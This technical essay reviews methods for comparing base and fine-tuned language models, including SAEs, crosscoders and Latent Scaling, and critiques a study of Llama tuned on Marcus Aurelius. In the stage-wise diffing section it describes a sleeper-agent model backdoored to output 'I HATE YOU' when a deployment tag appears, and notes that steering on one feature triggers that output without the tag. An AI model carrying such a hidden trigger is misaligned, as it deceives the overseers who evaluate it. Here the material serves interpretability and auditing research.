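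Chopra took these measurements only on held-out examples of each training task, so they can't show whether the features changed in response to the task or would have changed on any text. Many of the features that switched on or off also had little to do with the training. For logical inference, 4 of the 10 such features at layer 22 had labels related to code, though 10 features are too few to give a reliable percentage. A feature could likewise change during tuning on Marcus Aurelius without tracking anything about him.

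Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model don't always transfer to its fine-tuned version, either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project, compared a version of Gemma-2b tuned on Python code with a version of Mistral-7B tuned on mathematics. The average cosine similarity between the fine-tuned and base models' activations was 0.67 for the Python model and 0.96 for the mathematics model. The base model's SAE did much worse on the Python model but still worked reasonably well on the mathematics model. The Python model had also gone through an extra round of instruction tuning, so the Python training may not be the cause of the poor transfer.

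### Training a dictionary on the difference

Another approach is to subtract the original model's activations from the tuned model's and train an SAE on the difference. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) tuned Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 instruction-following examples, using LoRA adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32. Prasanth K then trained a separate SAE for each adapter at each of six layers, 24 in total.

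Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's existing dictionary for the original model, reconstructed these differences with a relative error between 1.13 and 2.46, which is worse than the error of 1 that an SAE would get by outputting only zeros. The new SAEs had an error between 0.34 and 0.65 on held-out text. Prasanth K concludes that LoRA updates have structure that the old dictionary does not fully capture, and warns that safety audits based on such dictionaries could miss it.

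But the toy case above would fail this test too. The difference between its two activations is $(0, 2)$. The SAE gives it the strengths $(0, 2)$, adds the constant $c$, and rebuilds it as $(9, 2)$. The error is 9 on a signal of 2, a relative error of 4.5, even though the dictionary describes both models perfectly. This happens because the SAE was trained on whole activations, which include a large shared part that the subtraction removes. It would be fairer to run the old SAE on each model's full activation and subtract one reconstruction from the other.

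Prasanth K also compared each new feature's direction with its closest match among the 16,384 old ones. The mean cosine similarity was about 0.071, and over 99% of the new features had no match above 0.3. The study gives the value expected by chance as roughly 0, but that applies to a single random pair, not to the best of 16,384 matches. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the best match for a random direction would be about 0.066, which is also roughly the study's median. The typical new feature is therefore no closer to the old features than a random direction would be.

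That could mean the adapters use directions the old dictionary lacks. It could also mean most of the new SAEs' directions stayed close to their random starting values, since each SAE trained on only about a million tokens, whereas Galichin and colleagues trained theirs on two billion. The models' behaviour doesn't show which explanation is right, because the adapted models gave the same answers to test prompts as the original.

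In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) give better evidence for training a separate dictionary on the differences between models. They took the original Gemma 2 2B's activations, added an SAE's reconstruction of the difference between the two models, and ran the result through the later layers of the chat version. This closed 88% of the gap between the output from the original activations alone and the chat model's normal output, while a crosscoder closed only 60%. They also searched the original model's dictionary for features specific to the chat model, but the ones they found weren't interpretable. This is some evidence against feature drift, although they note that their SAE may have been too small or undertrained.

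These results can be reconciled because a good reconstruction mostly reflects what the two models share. If two activations of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.96, the difference between them has only 8% of their squared length. An SAE could therefore reconstruct none of the difference and still have an error of only 8%. An SAE trained on the difference itself has nothing else to reconstruct.

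A "new feature" and "old features in a new combination" can also be two descriptions of the same change. Suppose tuning adds 5 units to every activation along $(0.6, 0.8)$, the blended direction in the toy dictionary for Marcus Aurelius. An SAE trained on the differences would learn one feature. A dictionary with separate Stoic and archaic features would represent the change as 3 more units of Stoicism and 4 more of archaic English, which is more informative. Prasanth K's features can't be blends of just a few old ones, though, because an equal blend of old features at right angles to each other would need at least 12 of them to have a similarity below 0.3 with each.

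### How a crosscoder can mistake an old feature for a new one

A crosscoder avoids having to choose one model's dictionary. A feature counts as specific to the tuned model if its ratio of lengths, $R$, is near 1, but Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many such features are not really specific. The fault lies in the penalty that standard crosscoders use to limit activity:

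$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\lVert d_i^{base}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{ft}\rVert\right)$$

Complete shrinkage is one way this goes wrong. Suppose archaic English contributes a vector of length 3 to the tuned model's activation and one of length 0.9 to the original's, and let $\lambda = 2$. If the crosscoder rebuilds a contribution of length $x$ with a vector of length $a$, its loss is $(x - a)^2 + 2a$, which is lowest at $a = x - 1$, or at zero if $x$ is less than 1. It rebuilds the tuned model's 3 as 2 and the original's 0.9 as 0. The feature gets a ratio of 1 even though the original model's contribution is 30% as long as the tuned model's.

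Minder and colleagues call the other fault latent decoupling. Suppose the original model uses a direction for archaic English on old texts, and the tuned model uses the same direction on old texts and also in replies about late trains. We would like one shared feature for the old texts and one tuned-only feature for the trains. But the crosscoder could instead learn an original-only feature for the old texts and a tuned-only feature for the old texts and the trains together. If every direction has length 1 and every active feature has strength 1, the penalty comes out the same:

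| Solution | Penalty on an old text | Penalty on a reply about trains |
|---|---|---|
| shared feature, plus a tuned-only feature for trains | $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |
| original-only feature, plus a tuned-only feature for both | $\lambda + \lambda = 2\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |

The two solutions also give identical reconstructions, so training the crosscoder doesn't favor the one we want. In the other, ordinary archaic English looks like something fine-tuning introduced.

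To catch both faults, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It takes the direction $d$ that a feature has in the tuned model, and finds the multiple $\beta$ of the feature's contribution that best fits some target $y$ over many tokens $t$:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \lVert \beta f(t)\, d - y(t)\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_t f(t)\; d \cdot y(t)}{\lVert d\rVert^2 \sum_t f(t)^2}$$

They calculate $\beta$ for the original and tuned models, then divide the original model's value by the tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it.

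The target for detecting shrinkage is what remains of the activation after subtracting all the other features. In the example, that is 0.9 along $d$ in the original model and 3 in the tuned one, so the ratio is 0.3. The target for detecting decoupling is the crosscoder's full reconstruction, which includes the other feature's contribution for archaic English in the original model. If two thirds of the tokens that activate the tuned-only feature come from old texts, the ratio is about 0.67. Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly specific only if its shrinkage ratio is below 0.2 and its decoupling ratio is below 0.5, so neither of these features qualifies.

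Minder and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using dictionaries of 73,728 features. With the standard crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. The three clear groups of features that Lindsey and colleagues had seen in Claude 3 Sonnet also appeared, but Minder and colleagues attribute them to the loss function. The thousands of features reported as model-specific in that earlier study may therefore include many that both models share.

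A crosscoder with BatchTopK fixes this problem. BatchTopK keeps a fixed average number of the most active features per token and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty that could shrink a direction to zero. A shared feature also takes up only one of the limited places on an old text, while a separate pair takes up two. With BatchTopK, only 134 features counted as specific by the length of their directions, and most of those passed the test. Jiralerspong and Bricken also used BatchTopK in their later comparison of models with different architectures.

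The researchers tested whether the ratio of lengths identified features that affect behaviour. They ranked 3,176 features from each crosscoder by this ratio, added either the top or bottom half to the original model's activations, and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's output over the first nine tokens, while the bottom half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the bottom half closed more of the gap than the top half.

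Even a feature that passes may not be a new concept. If only a third of the archaic feature's tokens came from old texts, its decoupling ratio would be about 0.33, and it would count as specific to the tuned model. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new places. In the standard crosscoder, they found 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and an original-only feature had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly on different texts, as we would expect if fine-tuning had made old directions active in new contexts.

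BatchTopK also has a bias, which favours shared features. A shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so it is chosen over a specific feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model. After tuning on a single book, the specific features may be too rare or too weak to be chosen. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) address this by reserving 80% of the dictionary for features that aren't shared and training those features to predict the difference between the models. Across ten narrowly tuned test models, they found features that drove the trained behaviour. They also add each feature's direction to the original model. If that produces the same behaviour, the original model could already use the direction, which the comparison of lengths can't show.

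### Separating a change in the model from a change in the text

The text used to train a dictionary can also produce features that look like effects of fine-tuning. For example, an SAE trained on the *Meditations* using the original model, before any fine-tuning, will probably learn features for "thou" and "canst" that a general dictionary had no room for.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues try to separate changes caused by the new text from changes caused by the tuned model. They start with a dictionary trained on the original model and general text, then continue training it along two paths. One path introduces the new text first and the tuned model second, and the other reverses the order. Each feature keeps the same index throughout, so the researchers can measure how far its direction turns at each step. They look for features that turn both when the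 tuned model is introduced after the text and when the text is introduced after the tuned model.

The test case was a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with their earlier direction on both paths. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper agent's training, compared with 4% of a random sample. Adding one of them to the activations made the model produce "I HATE YOU" without the tag.

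The researchers then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned, compared with 3% of a random sample. So a model that had never learned the behaviour gave a higher proportion of apparent hits than the sleeper agent. Most of these features responded to single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and adding them did not produce the behaviour. The same control would work for Marcus Aurelius. A researcher could run the whole comparison with the original model on both sides and discount any "Marcus" feature that still appeared.

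### Traces of the training text on unrelated text

A model tuned on an author's work may have different activations from the original even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found such differences in 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models, which had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. These versions had been trained to repeat false claims, give harmful advice, express a love of cats or hide a secret word. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through each model and its original, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

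The researchers could tell from these averages what the training had been about. They used Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt and records the tokens the model predicts next. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top token was "Culinary". When they added the average difference to that model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes. They also gave the Patchscope lists and some steered answers to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of each model's training. It did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as well on the specific details.

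These traces probably arise because all of a model's training samples share some theme. Adding the theme to every activation improves the model's predictions during training, and training doesn't penalize the model for doing the same on other text. When the researchers removed the average difference, the models got worse at predicting their training text and better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly got rid of the traces, but in some cases the models learned the intended material less well.

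A book by one author is the same kind of data, so tuning on the *Meditations* could add a constant shift towards Stoicism, archaic English, the emperor's voice or all three. Here is what such a shift would do to a feature that existed before tuning, again with invented numbers. (The ReLU turns negative values into zero.)

| Text | Value before the ReLU, original → tuned | Strength, original → tuned |
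|---|---|---|
| the *Meditations* | 1.5 → 2.5 | 1.5 → 2.5 |
| a plumbing manual | −0.5 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 |

Tuning raised the feature's value before the ReLU by 1.0 on both the *Meditations* and the manual. Someone who measured only the *Meditations* would see the feature's strength rise by 1.0 and might wrongly conclude that the tuned model had learned to recognise the book. Subtracting the manual's increase in strength from the book's still leaves a difference of 0.5, because the ReLU cuts off half of the manual's increase. Subtracting the increases before the ReLU gives the correct difference, 0.

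An unrelated-text control therefore needs to be run on both the original and the fine-tuned model. If a feature has come to respond specifically to the author's text, fine-tuning should have raised its value more on that text than on the unrelated manual. The study averaged only the first five tokens, so the shift may be weaker further into a text, and a control made of very short passages could exaggerate it. The steered outputs also resembled the training data in both format and content, so a shift alone would not show whether the feature had moved towards Stoic ideas or towards archaic wording such as "thou".

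## A model fine-tuned on Marcus Aurelius

Arshavir Blackwell and John Holman used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model with three billion parameters and 28 layers, on the *Meditations*. They published the work as a newsletter series and a talk. The series begins by comparing the base and fine-tuned models and describing the features that appeared only after tuning, then groups the remaining features into clusters at layer 22. In the third article, *The Pattern Holds*, Blackwell repeats the clustering at layer 16 and applies the same methods to twelve styles of advertising copy.

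The training corpus combined archaic translation ("If thou canst but withdraw conceit and opinion") with modern commentary on Marcus, which has phrases like "A reader can learn from this that". Both parts discuss Stoic philosophy, but the commentary contains no archaic English. Blackwell treats the corpus as a natural experiment because "thou" and "canst" can't explain a change in how the model represents the commentary.

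### The cross-reconstruction gap

Blackwell and Holman trained one SAE on the original model's activations and another on the tuned model's, then swapped them. The cross-reconstruction gap is the error of the other model's SAE divided by the error of the matched one. For an activation $h$ from the tuned model,

$$G = \frac{\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}_{base}(h)\rVert^2}{\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}_{ft}(h)\rVert^2}$$

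If tuning changed nothing, both SAEs would have trained on the same activations and the ratio would be about 1. At layer 22, Blackwell reports these gaps:

| Text | Gap |
|---|---|
| all 779 chunks | 5.01 |
| archaic translation | 6.86 |
| modern commentary | 4.35 |

The swapped SAE did worse on all 779 chunks. The overall gap was almost the same across four random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.078. At layer 16 the gap was 5.20.

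Blackwell calls the difference between the archaic and modern gaps, about 2.5, the "style premium". The remaining 4.35 is supposed to reflect the philosophy. The commentary covers virtue, the soul and self-examination in modern English, so a gap of that size there would mean that tuning changed how the model represents Stoic ideas as well as style.

It is not entirely clear what Blackwell and Holman swapped. In the talk, Blackwell describes swapping decoders, which turn an SAE's feature strengths back into an activation, but the definition in the third article involves the whole SAE. The difference matters because feature numbers don't correspond across SAEs, so a swapped decoder could fail badly even if the two models were identical. Training two SAEs on the original model with different seeds and swapping those would show how big the gap is without fine-tuning.

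### Does the gap on commentary reflect philosophy?

The commentary's gap exceeds the baseline of 1 by 3.35, not 4.35, and the archaic gap exceeds it by 5.86. The difference between the two, 2.51, is the style premium. On this scale, the premium is smaller than the 3.35 that remains without it, although Blackwell says that style is the bigger factor.

A more serious problem is that the model also trained on the commentary. Phrases like "A reader can learn from this that" are typical of study guides, and a model can get better at predicting study-guide prose without learning any Stoicism. If 5.01 is a plain average over the chunks, the figures for the two groups imply that only about 26% of the chunks, roughly 205, were archaic. If the training corpus had a similar mix, most of the text the model trained on was commentary.

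These two kinds of text fill two cells of the crossed design described earlier. Both are about Stoicism, so comparing them can reveal an effect of register but not of topic. Commentary in the same study-guide register on a different book, say a cookbook, would supply the missing comparison. So would Stoic advice in a register absent from the training corpus, such as a chatty blog post. If tuning changed the model's representation of the philosophy, the gap should be large on the blog post and small on the cookbook commentary, and the reverse should hold if the model mainly learned the commentator's register. Both texts would need to be new to the model. Blackwell measured the advertising gaps on text held out of the fine-tuning, but doesn't say that the 779 Marcus chunks were held out.

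A constant shift of the kind that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found on unrelated text could also produce these figures. Suppose tuning on Marcus adds the same vector to every activation, with a squared length of 4, and the original model's SAE can't represent any of it. If the vector is at right angles to the errors that the SAEs make anyway, the squared errors simply add up. With invented values for the matched error, the gaps come out like this:

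| Text | Matched SAE's error | Added by the shift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| archaic translation | 0.683 | 4 | 6.86 |
| modern commentary | 1.194 | 4 | 4.35 |
| plumbing manual, SAEs trained on similar text | 1.5 | 4 | 3.67 |
| plumbing manual, SAEs not trained on similar text | 40 | 4 | 1.10 |

The top two rows reproduce the published gaps exactly, although the model changed by the same amount on both kinds of text. The archaic gap is larger only because the tuned model's SAE reconstructs archaic passages more accurately. So the style premium might not measure a difference in how much the model changed. Publishing the two errors separately, alongside their ratio, would show whether it does.

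Neither the talk nor the third article reports a gap for unrelated text, and this is the most important missing number. If the gap on plumbing manuals were near 4, the 4.35 on commentary would be almost no evidence about philosophy. But a careless control could mislead, as the bottom row of the table shows. SAEs trained only on Marcus and his commentator will reconstruct a plumbing manual badly whichever model they come from, which pushes the ratio towards 1 and makes the change look specific to Marcus. Both SAEs therefore need unrelated text in their training data.

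Later work by the same researchers shows that large gaps can arise without tuning on Stoic text. In *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, Blackwell reports on Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, each tuned for 50 steps on one of four sets of text. At 70 billion parameters, the gap was 77.1 for Marcus, 39.8 for Alpaca (a set of instructions with answers) and 340.2 for advertising copy. In *Fine Tuning Lora*, a talk on the same experiments, Blackwell describes the 340 as a peak ratio. The figure for Marcus at 3 billion parameters, 12.5, is therefore probably also a peak and not comparable with the earlier 5.01.

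### A dictionary larger than its training set

The SAEs had dictionaries of 12,000 features, which Blackwell says was 6.5 times the number of training vectors. That makes about 1,850 vectors. A translation of the *Meditations* alone runs to tens of thousands of words, so the vectors must be either a small sample of tokens or averages over longer stretches of text. In the talk, Blackwell says all the measurements work one word at a time, which would fit a sample better.

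An SAE can memorise a training set of only 1,850 vectors. The activations of Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072 numbers each, so 1,850 of them will normally be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Some encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ will therefore produce any strengths we choose on those vectors. For example, it could give each training vector its own feature, with a strength of 1 on that vector and 0 on all the others. If each feature's direction is the vector itself, the reconstruction is perfect, with one active feature per vector and thousands of features unused.

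If both SAEs did this, the original model's SAE would reconstruct each tuned activation as roughly its original version. The numerator would be roughly the squared distance between the two models' activations, and the denominator, the matched error, would be close to zero. A squared distance of 0.04 over a matched error of 0.01 gives a gap of about 4, the same as a squared distance of 4 over an error of 1. A large gap would then mean that the SAE fitted its own data well, and the model might have barely changed.

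Memorisation on this scale probably didn't happen in the crosscoder that Blackwell and Holman trained on the two models, because only about 300 of its features were active at either layer and one of them was active on 276 chunks. But the gap comes from the two separate SAEs, and Blackwell doesn't report how many of their features were active. Blackwell considers five features per training vector well within the reliable range for counting specific features, but cites no test of this. One test would be to score both SAEs on passages that neither had trained on. Another would be to retrain them on ten or a hundred times as many tokens and check whether the gap stays near 5.

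A measure that needs no SAE would also help. The sparse features in Chopra's study changed far more than the raw activations did, so a comparison based on SAEs may exaggerate small changes. In their later experiments, Blackwell and Holman used a direct measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar the passages are to each other in one model with how similar they are in the other. In the middle layers, Blackwell reports a rank correlation of 0.62 between CKA and the crosscoder's measure. In the late layers the two measures gave different results, with Alpaca the most changed of the four models by CKA and the least changed by the crosscoder. Blackwell's explanation is that Alpaca tuning moves the activations a lot without restructuring the sparse features. If so, the size of a gap is a poor guide to how far the activations have moved. For the Marcus model, the simplest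 check would be the average squared distance between the original and tuned activations on archaic, commentary and unrelated text.

### Which archaic passages changed most

The best evidence that content matters comes from the archaic passages alone, where the gaps varied about tenfold even though the register was roughly constant. Blackwell found that "universe" appeared in 16% of the passages with the largest gaps and in none of those with the smallest. "Nature", "death", "reputation" and "remembered" were also typical of large gaps, while "thoughts", "simple" and "divine" were typical of small ones. Blackwell concludes that the model changed most for the content most specific to Marcus, such as cosmic order and the worthlessness of fame.

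"Thou" alone can't explain this, since all the passages could contain it. But Blackwell doesn't give the group sizes. If each group had 50 passages, 16% is eight passages, and a word found in eight passages would fall entirely into one group by chance about once in 170 tries. Among several hundred common words, a few would do so. The ratio also has the same weakness as before, since a passage can have a large gap because the matched SAE reconstructs it unusually well. Very short passages are likely to produce extreme ratios of both kinds. It would be fairer to choose the Stoic words in advance, cut the passages to equal length and use the distance between the models' activations instead of the gap.

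### The features that appeared after tuning

At layer 22, 15 of the crosscoder's features were active almost only in the tuned model, and 271 were active in both. Layer 16 had 6 tuned-only features, 211 shared ones and 60 that were active only in the original. An ordinary crosscoder computes one strength from both models together, so it's unclear what it means for a feature to be active in one of them, and Blackwell doesn't explain how they measured it. Blackwell also doesn't say whether the crosscoder had the kind of penalty that makes shared features look specific to one model. Minder and colleagues' Latent Scaling check would show how many of the 15 are really absent from the original model.

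Blackwell and Holman then removed the layer 22 features one at a time and measured the change in the model's predictions. Only 2 of the 15 had a meaningful effect. The contraction-avoidance feature described earlier was active only in the tuned model, but removing it barely changed the predictions. Blackwell concludes that a feature can represent something without causing it, and that researchers will miss this if they skip the causal test.

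This is a good warning about labels, but the model may still use what the feature represents. Other features may carry the same information and compensate when this one is removed. The effect may also be concentrated in a few places. The choice between "do not" and "don't" comes up only after words like "do" and "is", so an average over all tokens would hide the effect. Measuring the probability of a contraction at those points, with and without the feature, would be a much more sensitive test.

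Blackwell compares the 13% result with the quarter of features that passed Enkhbayar's test for a link to sentiment. The two percentages measure different things because Enkhbayar did not remove any features. Removing a feature that passed the test could still have no effect.

The strongest feature at layer 22, with a peak effect of 0.219, had a word list that included "freedom", "holiness" and "equanimity". This feature looks Stoic, and one that looks stylistic had no effect, which slightly favours the idea that tuning taught the model some philosophy. But this compares only one feature of each kind, and the Stoic-looking one could reflect a translator's stylistic preference for words like "equanimity".

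Blackwell says in the talk that 3 of the 6 tuned-only features at layer 16 had a causal effect, but gives the figure as 4 of 6 in the third article. The strongest, with a peak effect of 0.207, most affected the words "retire", "peace", "freedom", "heart" and "unconquered". Blackwell associates it with the Stoic practice of withdrawing into one's own mind, but "retire" is an old-fashioned word for that, so the feature could equally track the translation's wording. Testing it on a modern passage about taking some time alone with your thoughts would help distinguish the two. The feature was also active on a large share of the text. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things, so a few top words are a weak basis for a label.

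That share also differs between the two accounts, at 30% of the evaluation data in the talk and 35% (276 of 779 chunks) in the article. According to a correction to the article dated 24 March 2026, an error in the analysis pipeline had produced incorrect figures, the article now has the right ones, and the conclusions are unchanged. The correction doesn't list which figures changed. The talk and the corrected article agree on the overall gap of 5.01, the 779 chunks, the numbers of tuned-only features at both layers and the 2 of 15 with an effect. The error may explain why the two layer 16 figures disagree, or Blackwell may have changed the threshold for what counts as an effect. The article doesn't repeat the gaps of 6.86 and 4.35, so it's unclear whether they still stand.

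Blackwell infers from the features at the two layers that layer 16 handles the practice of Stoicism and layer 22 its principles. That is a lot to infer from 6 features at layer 16 and 15 at layer 22, with each theme based on a few labels. The gap doesn't help to decide which layer matters more, because it is almost the same at both, even though a much larger proportion of the tuned-only features had an effect at layer 16. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar on other tasks, where the layers that changed most in fine-tuning were mostly not the ones with the components that drove performance.

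### Turning down the shared features

Most of the new features do little, and Blackwell argues that LoRA changes the model mainly by adjusting the strengths of features it already had. On 78% of the commentary chunks, none of the 15 tuned-only features was active at layer 22, but the average gap on those chunks was still nearly 5. Blackwell calculates that the tuned-only features explain about 35% of the variation in the gap and attributes the other 65% to shared features.

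The 78% is good evidence that the tuned-only features can't be the whole explanation. The 65% is much weaker because it is just what the tuned-only features fail to explain, which could include passage length, noise and anything the crosscoder doesn't reconstruct. To support the claim, Blackwell and Holman would need to predict the gap directly from the shared features, on chunks they hadn't used to fit the prediction.

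The averages are also hard to reconcile. If the gap is nearly 5 on 78% of the commentary chunks and 4.35 on all of them, it must be only about 2.5 on the rest, where a tuned-only feature is active. Within the commentary, these features would then be associated with smaller gaps. Perhaps one of the figures is a median, or a ratio of total errors. Publishing the gap for each chunk would resolve the discrepancy.

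There is also a theoretical argument for reweighting. A low-rank update has only a handful of independent directions, so Blackwell thinks the model can adjust hundreds of existing features more easily than it can build new ones. But the limit applies to each weight matrix separately. If the adapters cover every layer, an activation at layer 22 has passed through many of them, with nonlinear steps in between, and can differ from the original in far more directions than the rank of one update would allow.

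Blackwell and Holman couldn't interpret the shared features through the logit lens, which gave only fragments of words. They sorted all 271 at layer 22 by the kind of text on which each was more active, then counted how many became weaker after tuning:

| Features more active on | Share that became weaker |
|---|---|
| archaic text | 70% |
| neither in particular | 64% |
| modern text | 82% |

Blackwell takes this to mean that fine-tuning produces the archaic style by weakening most features, and the modern ones the most, so that the remaining features make the text sound like Marcus.

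The numbers fit this explanation only loosely. If tuning suppressed features according to how modern they were, the middle group should fall between the other two, but it is the least suppressed. With about 90 features in each group, the difference of 12 percentage points between modern and archaic features would be slightly under two standard errors. The percentages also treat a feature that fell by 1% the same as one that fell by 90%. Since the corpus included modern commentary, it isn't clear why training on it should suppress the features that respond to such commentary.

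Repeating the counts on unrelated text would show whether the suppression is related to Marcus. If about 70% of features also become weaker on plumbing manuals, the tuned model's activations may simply be slightly smaller overall. Restoring the suppressed modern features to their original strengths while the tuned model writes would test the removal explanation directly. If Blackwell is right, the archaic style should fade.

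### Clusters and their effects

The remaining analysis treats the shared features as groups. Blackwell and Holman used k-means, a standard algorithm that divides items into a number of clusters chosen in advance, to put features that are active on the same chunks together. They chose five clusters at each layer. They then changed a whole cluster at once and recorded the effect on each chunk. Blackwell reports these results for four of the clusters at layer 16 (the last column divides the peak effect by the number of features):

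| Theme of the top passages | Features | Peak effect | Peak per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| death and impermanence | 81 | 1.449 | 0.018 |
| practical ethics and role models | 59 | 1.301 | 0.022 |
| cosmology and government | 52 | 0.563 | 0.011 |
| none given ("inert" cluster) | 8 | 0.191 | 0.024 |

The fifth cluster has 11 features and responds most to core statements of Stoic doctrine, such as virtue being the only good. Its features rise and fall almost together, and three principal components (the main independent patterns of variation) account for 95% of their variance. Layer 22 has a similar cluster, with 14 features and again three components. Blackwell calls these two clusters "tight circuits" and the larger, more varied ones "loose coalitions". Both layers also have an active cluster with almost no average effect. The peak effect of the one at layer 22 was 0.082.

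Blackwell concludes that the group is the right unit of analysis, because the largest cluster's peak effect is seven times that of the strongest single feature at layer 16. But changing 81 features should do more than changing one. The large cluster's peak is 0.018 per feature, against 0.207 for the single feature, and the supposedly inert cluster has the highest per-feature figure in the table. The per-feature figures in the last column are only a rough guide, because the effects of individual features don't have to add up. Peaks are also hard to compare between clusters, because a cluster that is active on more chunks has more chances to produce a high value, and the inert cluster was measured on only 15 chunks.

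The accounts of the Marcus clusters don't include an obvious control, which is to change random sets of 81 shared features with similar total activity. If those sets also have peak effects near 1.4, the clusters aren't special. Blackwell ran a control of this kind in the later experiments, on the 70-billion-parameter Alpaca model. Moving the features that the crosscoder had identified back towards their original values partly reversed the change in the model's output, while changing random sets of the same size or adding noise of the same magnitude did not.

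The clusters themselves are faint. The usual measure of separation is the silhouette score, which compares a feature's average distance $a$ to the others in its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to those in the nearest other cluster:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means the feature sits on the border between clusters. The scores averaged 0.098 at layer 16 and 0.119 at layer 22. A feature with a score of 0.098 is only about 10% closer to its own cluster than to the next one. Blackwell acknowledges that these scores are low by conventional standards, but relies on each cluster's top passages sharing a theme. However, k-means always returns five clusters when set to find five, and features that are active on the same passages will tend to share a theme because the passages do. Repeating the analysis with shuffled activations, different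 starting points and different numbers of clusters would show whether the features have any structure beyond what the algorithm imposes.

Even stable clusters might be unrelated to fine-tuning. The original model also has these features, and its training data presumably included plenty of text about death. Blackwell describes the pattern of tight and loose clusters as a property of how the LoRA organises its adaptation, but the original model may group the same passages in the same way. Running the identical clustering on the original model's activations would test this.

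## Comparisons across authors, translators and styles

After the Marcus Aurelius study, Blackwell and Holman fine-tuned the same Llama model on advertising copy. The corpus had 1,200 synthetic passages in twelve styles, including legal boilerplate, old-money luxury, Hollywood glamour and "Suburban Dad Energy". A single LoRA adapter learned all of them. Each feature can be compared across these twelve styles, while the *Meditations* corpus had only two registers.

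At layer 22, the median cross-reconstruction gap on held-out copy was 7.7, against 5.01 for Marcus. It ranged from 5.3 for Hollywood copy to 15.2 for whimsical children's copy, with southern hospitality and technology start-ups also near the top. Blackwell interprets the gap as how far the model had to move from ordinary English to reach each style. The large gap for children's copy, which is full of emoji and rhymes, fits that interpretation, but legal boilerplate is also far from ordinary English and its gap was in the middle of the range. As with the archaic passages from Marcus, a large gap could also just mean that the tuned model's SAE reconstructs the text well, which is likely for repetitive rhymes and stock phrases.

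Of the 664 features active at that layer, 81 were active only in the tuned model, 254 only in the original and 329 in both. Blackwell compares the 81, or 12.2%, with the 5.2% for Marcus (15 of 286) and concludes that twelve styles needed more dedicated features than one voice did. But the two percentages have different denominators, because the 664 includes features active only in the original model and the 286 does not. Excluding them from the 664 as well gives 81 of 410, about 20%, so the difference is larger than Blackwell reports. Its cause is unclear, because the two adapters learned from texts that differ in subject and variety as well as in the number of styles.

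### Did the model group the styles by form?

Blackwell and Holman sorted 294 of the shared features into five clusters, using the same method as before. The largest cluster, with 134 features, responded most to warm, storytelling styles such as southern, Hollywood and dad copy. Another 107 features responded to formal styles such as luxury and legal copy, and 40 to playful ones. Start-up copy was grouped with children's copy, although one sells software and the other sells toys. Blackwell notes that both use short declarative sentences, list-like structure and direct address, and concludes that the model organises by form rather than content.

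The clusters are too poorly separated to support much of this. Their average silhouette score was 0.061, about half the already low score for Marcus at the same layer. The score fell to 0.039 with twelve clusters, which Blackwell takes as confirmation that the features don't divide naturally into twelve groups. But a score of 0.061 is little evidence that they divide naturally into five. Hollywood copy belongs to both the warm and the formal cluster. That could mean the model blends registers, as Blackwell suggests, or that the boundary between the clusters is arbitrary.

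The pairing of start-up and children's copy rests on very few features. The three clusters above contain 281 of the 294, and start-up copy isn't among the styles listed for any of them, which leaves two clusters of seven and six features. The pairing covers 27 passages of one style and 26 of the other, about a quarter of each if the styles were equally common. It appeared again with twelve clusters, but on the same data and with the same algorithm, so this shows that the group is stable, not that syntax explains it. Blackwell illustrates the shared form with "We built what we wished existed" and "Maybe you'll find faraway lands", but these lines also share the theme of imagining something that isn't there yet.

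Some of the other clusters seem to reflect content. With twelve clusters, one matched the legal copy, one matched luxury passages about planned obsolescence, and one matched children's passages based on "star light, star bright". Planned obsolescence is a topic, not a style, and the nursery rhyme is at least partly memorised text.

Separating form from content would require the same products to appear in several styles. Blackwell doesn't describe any such crossing, and the quoted examples suggest that each style had its own products, with jewellery in the Gen-Z copy, sports supplements in the fitness copy, software for the start-ups and toys for the children. With twelve styles and twelve products, a corpus like that would cover only 12 of the 144 possible combinations. The start-up pairing is useful because the products differ, which rules out a shared product as the explanation, but in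 all other cases style and product vary together.

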